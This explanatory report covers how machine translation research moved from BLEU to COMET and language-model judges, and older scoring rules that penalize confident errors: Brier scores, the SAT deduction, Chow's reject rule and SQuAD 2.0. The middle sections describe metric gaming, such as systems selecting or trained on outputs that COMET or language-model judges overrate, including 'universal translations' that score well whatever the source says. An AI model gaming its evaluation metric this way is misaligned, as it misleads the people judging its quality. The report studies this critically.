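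The 2022 paper also compared metrics by plain pairwise accuracy on a separate set of ratings, mostly by professionals, covering 13 language pairs and 564 pairs of systems. MetricX XXL scored 86.2%, COMET-22 84.2%, chrF 76.2% and BLEU 70.7%. These results weaken the objection that the verdict became clear only after the organizers changed the scoring rule.

### Which causes the evidence can separate

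The clearest cause is that a much better metric became available. In Microsoft's data, where the systems and judges were the same for every metric, replacing BLEU with chrF raised accuracy by one percentage point, while replacing it with COMET raised it by nearly nine. chrF had correlated with human ratings better than BLEU in every WMT metrics task from 2015 to 2019, but such a small advantage gave researchers little reason to change. Mathur and colleagues had called for BLEU's retirement before COMET appeared, partly because other neural metrics performed well, so the case against BLEU did not depend on COMET.

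Better human ratings also helped turn specialists against BLEU, though those ratings did not have to use MQM. Kocmi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with ordinary 0–100 scores from qualified bilinguals. Poor ratings, however, could have led specialists to keep BLEU. In 2022, WMT still had crowd workers compare translations with a reference for six language pairs into English, and it discarded 63% of their ratings for failing quality checks. A BLEU variant agreed best with the remaining ratings, while BLEU came fourth, COMET-22 ninth and MetricX XXL eleventh. Freitag and colleagues suspected that the workers had merely compared the wording with the reference, as BLEU does. The professional ratings covered different language pairs, so the raters may not be the only reason the results differed.

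The popular idea that translation systems had outgrown BLEU has less support. WMT's 2019 organizers had found that metrics' correlations with human judgments often fell when only the best few systems were compared. Mathur and colleagues showed that this happens with any small group of similar systems, good or bad. Among German-to-English systems, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human order of those ranked second to fifth and was exactly opposed to it for the top four. A correlation that changes this much when one system is replaced cannot show whether BLEU fails on good translations. BLEU had also agreed less well with human judgments in earlier years, when strong rule-based systems competed. There is better evidence that systems had become too good for crowd workers to judge reliably.

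The effects of free software and of the organizers' standing are harder to isolate, because COMET had both advantages and higher accuracy. Availability clearly limited which metrics anyone could recommend. Kocmi and colleagues left out YiSi because they could not obtain it, and in 2022 the top-ranked MetricX XXL had no public version, while COMET-22 did. But chrF had been free for years without displacing BLEU, so free software was not enough by itself.

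The organizers could name a replacement and change the official test, which no single author could do. They also had a stake in the outcome, since several worked at Unbabel, which made COMET, or at Google, which made BLEURT, and these two companies paid for the MQM ratings. The studies were not fully independent either, since Mathur, Kocmi and Freitag all co-wrote the 2022 paper. The strongest reply to these concerns is that COMET also beat BLEU by a wide margin on Microsoft's ratings, which neither company paid for. COMET still has weaknesses of its own, such as overlooking wrong numbers and names.

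## 2020 to 2026: how far translation research has actually switched

At the end of 2022, WMT's metric specialists told researchers to stop using BLEU, and COMET was the obvious replacement. By 2025, the organizers of WMT's translation contest were ranking systems without BLEU in nearly every language pair. Translation researchers were slower to change. Through 2023, almost all of their papers still reported BLEU, and most of those that used COMET reported it alongside BLEU. COMET has also proved to have serious faults, and WMT now trusts language models more than COMET to judge translations, and trusts people most.

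### BLEU's share of papers after COMET

*Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2025) reviewed 345 ACL and EMNLP conference papers from 2020 to 2023 that evaluated translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them and COMET in 10.4%.

| Metric | Papers (of 345) |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 341 |
| COMET | 36 |
| chrF | 30 |
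| METEOR | 17 |
| BERTScore (neural) | 15 |
| TER | 15 |
| BLEURT (neural) | 10 |

All neural metrics combined appeared in less than a quarter of the papers. BLEU's share is the same, to the decimal, as the one Marie and colleagues found for 2010 to 2020. Only four papers left BLEU out, so at least 32 of the 36 that reported COMET must also have reported BLEU. By reporting both, researchers gained a better metric while keeping their results comparable and avoiding objections from reviewers.

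The count pools four years, which hides any trend. COMET did not exist when ACL met in July 2020, and the call to stop using BLEU came in December 2022, so it could have influenced only the papers at the two 2023 conferences. COMET's share in 2023 alone may have been well above 10%.

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests wider use, estimating that almost 1,000 papers had used COMET in an evaluation. That is a large number for a metric less than four years old, but it comes from a citation database and does not show what share of translation papers used COMET. Neither study shows how many authors dropped BLEU after 2023.

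Researchers did change how they computed BLEU. SacreBLEU, a better way of computing it, spread faster than any new metric. Few authors used SacreBLEU in its first years, but Cavalin and colleagues found references to it in 183 of the papers they inspected.

### How WMT came to rank systems

For their 2025 automatic ranking, Kocmi and colleagues combined five scores from three families of metrics:

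- **Language models as judges.** GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A each scored the translations without seeing a reference.
- **Trained metrics with a reference.** These were Google's MetricX-24 and XCOMET, a later member of the COMET family.
- **A trained metric without a reference.** This was CometKiwi, also from the COMET family.

When the reference translation is good, metrics that use it usually match human ratings better than metrics that don't, but a bad reference can distort their scores. Trained metrics that don't use a reference can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. The prompt for the two judges named the target language, which should have made that mistake less likely.

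The five scores use different scales, so the organizers subtracted the median system's score from each system's score and divided by the distance between the 25th percentile and the best score. Suppose five systems score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 10 on one metric. The median is 70 and the 25th percentile is 60, so the distance is 30. The best system gets 0.67 and the worst gets −2. Dividing by the full range of 80 would have let the very bad system push the other four scores closer together. The organizers then averaged each system's five rescaled scores and converted the result to a scale on which 1 is best.

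An average can conceal a sharp disagreement, as these English-to-Czech results show. Higher is better in every column except the last.

| System | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX-24 | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Combined rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 3.4 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 8.6 |
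| Claude 4 | 0.606 | 0.522 | −7.9 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 8.8 |

Laniqo and Claude 4 were almost level in the last column. But Laniqo scored well above Claude 4 on all three trained metrics, and Claude 4 scored more than ten points above Laniqo with both judges. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the two systems were about equally good, a result that none of the five metrics showed.

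Human rankings overrode the automatic ranking where they existed, but people judged only half of the language pairs and about 18 systems in each. The automatic ranking was final for everything else.

WMT planned to rely far more on human judges in 2026, and the conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the resulting report under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". In a contrastive evaluation, annotators see several systems' translations of the same text side by side. A dynamic evaluation adjusts which systems people judge next as it proceeds, for example by assigning more judgments to the apparent leaders. Both methods reduce the effort of having people judge so many systems.

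### COMET's own faults

Unlike COMET, BLEU gives an empty translation a score of zero and a translation in the wrong script almost zero. Zouhar and colleagues replaced one online service's Russian output from WMT's 2023 contest with other text. COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, normally gives scores between 0 and 1.

| Text scored as a Russian translation | COMET-22 |
|---|---|
| The service's Russian translation | 0.853 |
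| Its Ukrainian translation of the same text | 0.797 |
| Its Chinese translation of the same text | 0.536 |
| Fluent but unrelated Russian sentences | 0.463 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 |

A score of 0.797 alone would give a reader no reason to suspect that the output was in Ukrainian. COMET also gave six of the service's 2,075 real English-to-Chinese translations a lower score than it gave an empty line.

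The likely cause is the training data, which probably included no ratings of empty translations. COMET also learned how high the ratings usually were for each language pair. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of the English-to-German data, its average score for the same German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. Scores for different language pairs are therefore not comparable, although many papers average them.

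COMET scores also depend on the software. The same translations and the same COMET model gave these results under two versions of the COMET package:

| Language pair | Version 1.1.2 | Version 2.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| English–Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| German–English | 0.851 | 0.855 |
| Chinese–English | 0.795 | 0.803 |

The newer version raises the German score by four points out of 100 and lowers the Chinese score by five. Users with an outdated version of Python get the old package even when they request the latest one. Running COMET with 8-bit numbers to save time does more damage. For English to German, it raised the average score from 0.822 to 0.852 but cut pairwise accuracy from 88.5% to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

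Papers often omit the details readers need to spot such problems. Of the 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 that Zouhar and colleagues examined, all of which cited COMET, 50 (12%) reported COMET scores without naming the model. The rate among papers that used COMET is at least that high, since some of the 417 may have only cited it. Before SacreBLEU, BLEU scores had much the same problem, but the unreported detail was tokenization rather than package version.

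Zouhar and colleagues released a similar remedy, sacreCOMET, a small program that prints a line with the Python version, the COMET version, the numerical precision and the model. It can also look up the right paper to cite, since most authors cited only the original 2020 paper whichever model they had used. For bad output, they advised scoring any empty or wrong-language translation as zero and running BLEU or chrF as a check.

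BLEU and chrF were poor at detecting catastrophic translations at WMT in 2025. Lavie and colleagues defined these as translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a metric flags most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For English to Serbian, where some systems had used the wrong script, a second human annotator scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42%, BLEU 18% and chrF 17%.

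### How choosing outputs by COMET inflates COMET

A developer can raise a system's COMET score by outputting whichever candidate translation COMET rates highest. Suppose a system writes four equally good translations of a sentence, and COMET, which makes small errors, scores them 0.81, 0.84, 0.79 and 0.82. Choosing at random would score 0.815 on average, while choosing the highest scores 0.84, even though the translation is no better. Real candidates differ in quality, so this method often improves translations, but it also selects ones that COMET overrates.

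A common variant, minimum Bayes risk decoding, scores each candidate translation against the other candidates instead of a human reference, then outputs the one with the highest average score. Unbabel, the company behind COMET, used it for Unbabel-Tower70B, its entry in WMT's 2024 contest. According to Zouhar and colleagues, that entry dominated every automatic metric but did much less well with human judges. It led even on metrics other than COMET, presumably because trained metrics share many of the same errors.

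Training a system directly on COMET can cause worse failures. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model trained this way learned "universal translations", sentences that COMET scored highly whatever the source text said.

Researchers had tuned systems to BLEU for two decades, so gaming a metric was not new. But a system tuned to BLEU had to reproduce words from a human translation to score well, whereas one tuned to a neural metric can raise its score by exploiting blind spots that nobody has listed.

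The organizers of the 2025 contest included language models as judges partly to counter this, but Kocmi and colleagues noted that some teams had already used the same judging method as a reward in training. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry that generates a pool of candidate translations, has language models compare them two at a time, and outputs the one with the most votes. If language models also decided the contest, entries like this would have the same advantage that Unbabel's had on COMET.

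### COMET's poor showing in 2025

COMET performed badly in the 2025 test of metrics. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for comparing whole systems and a separate accuracy measure for comparing translations of the same segment. Each segment is a paragraph of about 100 words.

| Evaluator | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (uses OpenAI's o3) | 0.846 | 0.549 |
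| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (neural) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 |

CometKiwi did worse on whole systems than a metric deliberately restricted to the translation, without the source or a reference. The restricted metric scored 0.572.

Gaming explains part of this, since COMET-22 matches BLEU once the systems that may have been tuned to a metric are excluded. But it led BLEU by nearly nine percentage points in Microsoft's 2021 data, so something else must have changed as well. The 2025 test had harder texts, longer segments and more varied languages than earlier ones. In an interview with Slator, Lavie pointed to the metrics' training data, which came from an earlier era and had left COMET in particular with biases.

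BLEU's respectable result also deserves some discounting, partly because many of the human references were excellent, which researchers cannot count on. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which the reference was the best translation with pairs in which it ranked in the middle or lower. BLEU's accuracy was 0.151 lower in the second group, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. Even so, Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why string-based metrics did so well.

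Language models were clearly the best at ranking systems. The results favor large language models in general more than reasoning in particular. TASER, which has o3 reason about each translation, supports Lavie's view in the interview that models capable of reasoning deserve the credit, but GPT-4.1 did just as well with a simple prompt and no separate reasoning step. On single segments, the same models were often worse than chrF, so the system-level figures are a poor guide for a company deciding whether a particular translation is safe to publish.

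Cost is another obstacle to using such judges. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland (2026) describes them as potentially complex and costly to develop and run, and proposes a cheaper system. Smaller models may be enough. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed better with human rankings of systems than traditional neural metrics did. A free model that runs on a university's own hardware would remove one practical reason for preferring BLEU.

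### What a gap between two scores means

Researchers already had a feel for what a difference in BLEU meant. To give them the same feel for newer metrics, Lavie and colleagues calculated how large a lead on each metric has to be before human ratings are likely to differ significantly. For every pair of systems in the 2025 data, they recorded the gap in the metric and whether the human ratings differed significantly. They used these results to fit a curve for the probability of a significant human difference, which could only rise as the gap grew, and found the gap at which it reached 80%. They did the same for statistical significance on the metric itself.

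| Metric | Gap for an 80% chance of significance on the metric | Gap for an 80% chance that human ratings agree and differ significantly |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

For each of these metrics, the gap that people confirm is three to four times the gap that passes a significance test. A paper can report a significant COMET gain of 0.005 that human judges would probably not confirm. A larger test set makes this worse, because with enough sentences almost any gap becomes significant. Zouhar and colleagues therefore recommend MT-Thresholds, an online tool that shows how noticeable a metric gap is to people.

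These tables weaken the argument for keeping a metric because it is familiar, since authors can now look up how much a COMET gain matters. They also make many published gains look small, so authors have little incentive to cite the tables.

### Languages that neural metrics do not cover

For most of the world's languages, researchers cannot switch to COMET. A neural metric is reliable only for languages its underlying model has learned, which number about a hundred according to Cavalin and colleagues. Almost 7,000 languages lack enough data to train even a translation system. BLEU and chrF need only a reference translation, so researchers can still use them for languages the model hasn't learned.

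WMT faced this problem in 2025 with Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Kocmi and colleagues did not know whether any of their five metrics worked for these languages, so they ranked the systems by chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts short word sequences. They chose it even though they considered it a poor match for human judgment.

Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in nearly every other language pair, but came 21st of 35 systems for Bhojpuri, where chrF++ replaced the neural metrics. It may translate Bhojpuri badly, or it may have lost an advantage that existed only on neural metrics. The chrF++ scores do not show which explanation is right.

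Cavalin and colleagues think a small change, averaging the scores of individual sentences, could make string-based metrics work much better. BLEU instead pools matches over the whole test set, which gives long sentences more weight. If one sentence has 10 matches among 40 words and another has 5 among 5, pooling gives 15/45, or 0.33, while averaging gives 0.63. On WMT's 2023 data, averaging raised BLEU's correlation with expert ratings from 0.425 to 0.776 and chrF's from 0.392 to 0.806, compared with 0.923 for COMET.

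This would be an easy improvement if it held up, but there are two reasons to doubt it. The human ratings covered languages such as German, Chinese and Japanese, but none of the poorly resourced languages the proposal is meant to help. A rough check against the 2025 data also suggests that averaging segment scores makes little difference, since BLEU got 0.770 on soft pairwise accuracy, which averages them, and 0.767 on ordinary pairwise accuracy, which does not.

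COMET's coverage can also be uneven among the languages it nominally supports. According to Machine Translate, two researchers at WMT 2026 presented a correction for a bias in COMET between Indian scripts, which they traced to how the metric splits text into tokens.

### Human evaluation in research papers

If automatic metrics are this fragile, researchers have more reason to have people evaluate translations. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) checked how many do, using all 108 papers with "Translation" or "MT" in the title from the 2025 NAACL, ACL and EMNLP conferences.

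| Human evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Present, including small-scale | 26 |
| Missing | 55 |
| Not required | 27 |

About a third of the 2025 papers that needed a human evaluation had one, compared with at most 15% of papers in the survey by Marie and colleagues, so practice seems to have improved. Part of the rise may come from different definitions, because the new count includes small studies of a single feature, such as terminology, while the old one excluded evaluations limited to one type of error. Many of the 2025 evaluations also followed improvised procedures that nobody else could repeat.

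Zouhar and Kocmi blame awkward software as well as cost. They built Pearmut to make a human evaluation as easy to run as SacreBLEU. In a trial with five researchers, setting up a basic evaluation took an average of 11 minutes with Pearmut and 19 to 25 minutes with four other tools. Five people are too few to prove much, and the time saved is small next to the hours that annotators need. WMT nonetheless adopted Pearmut for its 2026 evaluation.

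A more radical way to cut the cost is to let a metric assist human judges instead of replacing them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, have people rate a small random sample of translations from two systems and run the metric on everything. They estimate the true difference between the systems as:

difference = λ × M_rest + (H − λ × M_sample)

Here H is the average difference in human scores on the sample, M_sample is the difference in metric scores on the same sample, M_rest is the difference in metric scores on the remaining texts, and λ sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose the first system leads by 2 points in human scores on the sample, and its lead in metric scores is 5 points on the sample but only 4 on the rest. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 2 + (2 − 2.5), or 1.5 points. The formula lowers the estimate because the larger metric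 lead on the sample shows that the sample happened to be favorable to the first system.

For any fixed λ, a biased metric does not bias the result, because its errors cancel out on average between the two parts. A research group could therefore use BLEU, COMET or a language model and still get an unbiased answer, but a good metric reduces the number of human ratings needed. The fraction saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and metric differences on individual texts, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the ratings.

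## Earlier scoring that penalized wrong answers: weather forecasts, exams and question answering

Translation researchers argued about which score best reflected quality. Encouraging language models to abstain would require a different kind of change, because the headline score would have to rate a confident mistake below an admission of doubt. Weather forecasters, exam boards and question-answering researchers have all tried scores that account for uncertainty. Forecasters have kept theirs for about sixty years, but the best-known exam board dropped its version.

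### Brier's score

A forecast of "rain" or "no rain" doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters to predict something other than what they expected. It was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than what the weather would be. He proposed a score for probability forecasts that would remove this temptation.

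For each possible outcome, the score takes the probability that the forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. It adds these squares together and averages the totals over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose it rains on Monday and stays dry on Tuesday, and two forecasters gave these chances of rain:

| Forecaster | Monday (rain) | Tuesday (dry) | Average |
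|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90%, then 60% | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | 0.37 |
| B: 100% both days | 0 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1.00 |

Both forecasters leaned toward rain on both days, so a count of right and wrong calls would give each of them one out of two. Brier's score gives them different scores because A was less sure on Tuesday.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misstating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is p but announces f. The score will be 2(1 − f)² if it rains and 2f² if it doesn't, so the forecaster should expect:

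p × 2(1 − f)² + (1 − p) × 2f² = 2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the term before it is smallest when f equals p. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.42 for announcing 70%, 0.50 for announcing 50%, and 0.60 for announcing certain rain. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

A forecaster who admits to not knowing still scores worse than one who knows. In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Announcing a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19 (lower is better). A forecaster with no skill does best by quoting the usual frequency of rain, and one who gave only 0% or 100% chances without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

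Some of Brier's colleagues disliked the score when the Bureau tried it on experimental six-hour forecasts. He attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how rarely anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

### How the Weather Bureau adopted probabilities

The Bureau took another fifteen years to bring probabilities to the whole country. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks traces modern rain probabilities back to 1920 and describes local trials in the mid-1950s by the Bureau and by a private company, the Travelers Weather Service. He also quotes the meteorologist Edward Epstein, who wrote in 1966 that probabilities would have spread much sooner if not for doubts about how to use and interpret them, especially among the meteorologists who had to issue them.

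Head office could overrule those doubts. In June 1965 George Cressman, the director of National Meteorological Services, sent the regional directors a plan for rain probabilities and asked for comments. He argued that forecasts would be more useful if the public knew how uncertain they were, but that the public would first need educating and some forecasters would need training. Diemer (1966), in *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs*, describes the test that followed in the western states, where six forecast centers and 26 local stations made daily rain probabilities from October 1965 to March 1966 without releasing them to the public. The regional office scored them with a version of Brier's formula and sent the results back every month. In January the office added more stations, whose staff had to sign a slip confirming they understood the instructions.

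Each score compared the forecaster with climatology, the normal frequency of rain at that place and season:

S = 100 × (1 − B/B_c)

Here B is the forecaster's Brier score and B_c is the score from always forecasting climatology. If climatology scores 0.20 and the forecaster 0.15, S is 25, a 25% improvement. Over the six months, the local stations' average improvement was 21% for forecasts up to 36 hours ahead and 6% for those from 36 to 72 hours. The instructions for the second group warned that forecasters tended to overuse the high probabilities.

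National accounts date the public program to 1965, though many western stations were still practicing in early 1966. The change required months of training and a great deal of paperwork, but it did not make old forecasts useless. Nor did competitors have to agree to it, because the Bureau employed the forecasters, issued the forecasts and kept the scores.

Some forecasters shaded their probabilities even under a proper scoring rule. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed forecasters at the National Weather Service (formerly the Weather Bureau) and received 689 replies to 1,015 questionnaires. About half said they were influenced by how they thought the public would interpret a probability. Some moved their forecasts toward a definite yes or no, and others moved toward climatology. Either change worsens the expected Brier score, so these forecasters evidently cared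 about something besides the score. Murphy and Winkler recommended more training in probability and continuing public education.

In January 1972, a statistical method began producing the national rain probabilities that forecasters had previously made by judgment (Dallavalle, 2020, *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*). Local forecasters could then measure themselves against the computer's forecasts as well as against climatology. The National Weather Service's *Verification Procedures* (2003) still required both comparisons. Software collected the forecasts twice a day and evaluated them using the Brier score and a check of how often it rained after each stated probability. The same rules used ordinary error in degrees for temperature, so probability scoring supplemented the older measures rather than replacing them.

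Wilks considers the official rain probabilities so well calibrated that users can treat them as the true chance of rain. In 1966, before any record existed, Epstein thought a 50% forecast might mean a true chance anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Scoring alone does not explain the improvement, since forecasters also gained experience and better computer models.

The National Weather Service's *Verification* (2022) tells managers not to use scores as the criteria for rating a forecaster, because no two people face the same weather and a score seldom captures the full quality of someone's forecasts. It also asks managers to keep individual results confidential, which gives forecasters less reason to game them. An exceptional score can still count toward an award.

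Commercial forecasters also have to satisfy customers. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, who compared 7 million rain probabilities from the Weather Service and two private companies, note that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasts of 50%. By the algebra above, a forecaster who believes 50% and announces 60% expects a score only 0.02 worse. A company might accept the worse score if customers take "50%" to mean that the forecaster has no idea.

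### Probability scores as headline metrics

The Weather Service routinely scores probabilities. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, has gone further by including probability scores among its headline metrics.

ECMWF adopted these scores together with its member states. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports both conventional measures of a single best forecast and measures of probability forecasts. The probabilities come from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. One headline measure is the share of ensemble temperature forecasts with a large error, calculated using a score that extends Brier's idea from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature. That share fell from about 7% to 3% over twenty years.

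A standing committee can change the list of headline scores. Haiden, Richardson and colleagues describe how the verification subgroup of ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee recommended adding the temperature measure and a second new score, both for ensemble forecasts. Machine translation had no comparable body, since WMT's organizers could change their own contest but not what authors reported elsewhere.

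ECMWF also ranks outside teams by probability scores in AI Weather Quest, a contest for AI forecasts about three to four weeks ahead. For temperature, rainfall and pressure, teams divide 100% among five ranges that are equally common in the historical record. Suppose the outcome falls in the middle range. The score compares running totals, starting from the lowest range:

| Forecast | Running totals | Sum of squared errors | Skill score |
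|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on each range | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 100% on the fourth range | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | −1.5 |
| 100% on the middle range | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct running totals are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the skill score is 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the error in the first row. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, a team that only repeats climatology gets zero, and a negative score means it did worse than that. A confident forecast that misses by one range therefore scores well below one that repeats climatology. Even with these rules, 42 teams took part in the first competitive year, and a team led by Microsoft won the December to February round (ECMWF, 2026).

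### The SAT's quarter-point deduction

The SAT, a US college admissions test, used a much simpler penalty. Until 2016, students earned one point for a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, lost a quarter of a point for a wrong one, and got zero for a blank. A student who guesses blindly among five choices is right one time in five on average, so the expected gain is 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0. In general, a deduction of 1/(k − 1) cancels the expected gain from blind guessing among k choices.

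A student who can rule out some of the choices should guess:

| Choices ruled out | Chance of a correct guess | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.38 |

Even with the deduction, therefore, guessing never lowered a student's expected score below that of leaving the question blank. The deduction was meant to remove the reward for luck, and it was too small to reward a student for admitting uncertainty.

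The quarter-point deduction also had no effect on the ranking of students who answered every question. On a test with N questions, a student who gets R right and the other N − R wrong scores R − (N − R)/4, or 1.25R − N/4, which puts students in the same order as R does. The deduction could change the order only when some students left more blanks than others.

In March 2014 the College Board, which owns the SAT, announced that it would stop deducting points for wrong answers. Students would earn one point per correct answer, a method the College Board (2014) called "simpler" and "more transparent", and were encouraged to answer every question. Education Week (2014) described the aim as taking some of the strategy out of the test. Inside Higher Ed explained that under the old rule, students played "strategy games" about when they had ruled out enough answers to make a guess worthwhile. Mathematically,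 ruling out one was enough, but students had to know that, and those who could afford coaching were more likely to have learned it. The College Board announced free online test preparation on the same day.

The redesign also cut the answer choices from five to four. An April 2014 article in Education Week reports that the fifth choice had added little to what the questions measured. To keep blind guessing from raising scores on average, the College Board would have had to increase the deduction to a third of a point.

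Competition may also have mattered, because a test that seems less punishing is easier to sell to students. The rival ACT, which did not deduct points for wrong answers, had recently overtaken the SAT, with 1.8 million test-takers to 1.7 million in the class of 2013. The College Board did not give competition as a reason for the scoring change.

Colleges compare scores from different years, so the main difficulty in changing the scoring was keeping those scores comparable. *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores* (1981) had already examined whether the SAT could stop deducting points without changing what its scores meant. The College Board dropped the deduction in 2016, when it was already changing the test's content, format and overall scale, so this added little further disruption. It has not brought the deduction back, including in the digital SAT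 that replaced the paper test.

### Knowledge and willingness to guess

Suppose two students know the same amount and can each rule out two choices on the same 20 questions. If one guesses on all 20 and the other leaves them blank, the one who guesses will score 3.3 points higher on average, even after the deduction for wrong answers, for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

Test researchers had long suspected that students differ in how they guess. Price (1964), in *Group Approach to the Analysis of Individual Differences in the Randomness*, aimed to find out whether students with similar ratios of right to wrong answers guessed with different degrees of randomness, and to develop scoring methods that account for these differences.

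In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), the economist Katherine Baldiga tested the effect of the penalty directly. She gave people practice questions from SAT history tests and varied whether wrong answers lost points. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. With a small penalty, and with the task presented as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of this gap. People who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

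Baldiga, now publishing as Katherine Coffman, and David Klinowski studied a change to Chile's national university entrance exam, where the stakes were real, in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (2020). When the exam stopped penalizing wrong answers, the gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and so did the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates.

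David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel had reached a similar conclusion from theory in *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993). They showed that under the usual deduction, a student who maximizes the expected score never gains by leaving an answer blank, and that fair instructions are hard to write for students with other goals. They recommended counting only correct answers.

This is a good argument for exams, where the purpose is to compare people and a wrong answer harms nobody. It applies poorly to forecasts and chatbots, because their users may act on a wrong answer. Developers can also retrain a model that answers too readily or too rarely, whereas an exam board can't change how willing a nervous student is to answer. But for these systems too, scores with any penalty for wrong answers still depend on both what a system knows and how it decides when to answer, so two systems with equal knowledge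 can get different scores.

### Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases

Computer scientists faced the same problem with machines that read printed characters. If the reading of a digit is uncertain, the machine can reject it and pass it to a person. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), by C. K. Chow of IBM, works out when the machine should do so, building on a result he published in 1957.

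Suppose a correct reading costs nothing, a rejection costs r and a mistake costs m. If the machine's best guess is right with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p) × m on average, so the machine should accept it only if 1 − p is at most r/m. If paying a person to read a rejected case costs 10 cents and a misread digit costs $2, the machine should reject whenever its chance of error is above 5%.

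Chow proved that this rule gives the lowest possible error rate for any given rejection rate. A stricter limit always reduces errors but increases rejections, and the two rates together describe a system better than either alone. The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct, so an overconfident machine will reject too few cases.

Whoever ran the machine could apply the rule without anyone's permission, by estimating the costs and setting the limit. It became the starting point for later research on classifiers that can decline to answer. It did not provide a headline metric, because costs differ between users and a public benchmark has to pick one cost ratio or report a whole curve.

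### SQuAD 2.0 puts unanswerable questions in the score

In SQuAD, a popular test from Stanford University, systems answered questions by selecting words from a given paragraph. The paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could score well by picking the most plausible phrase without checking whether it answered the question.

In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying paragraph. Crowd workers wrote these questions to resemble answerable ones, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, a question might be about when a bridge closed, while the paragraph gave only the date it opened. A system earned full marks on such a question if it abstained and none if it answered. One strong system that had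 scored 86% on the original test scored 66% on SQuAD 2.0.

These questions counted in the same average as the rest, so nobody could report the main score without them. They made up about half of the evaluation data, so a system that ignored them could not rank well. Developers adopted the new version quickly, and by 2019 the best systems had passed the human score. Researchers then moved to harder tests, but abstention counted toward the headline score for as long as they used the benchmark.

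SQuAD 2.0, however, gave zero for abstaining on an answerable question, the same as for a wrong answer, so it did not reward a system for being unsure. If a system sees a 30% chance that no answer exists, a 40% chance that phrase A is right and a 30% chance that phrase B is, it will score best on average by answering A, although A is more likely wrong than right. The test treated "no answer" as one more possible correct answer and measured whether systems could recognize when it applied.

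### HELM reports calibration beside accuracy

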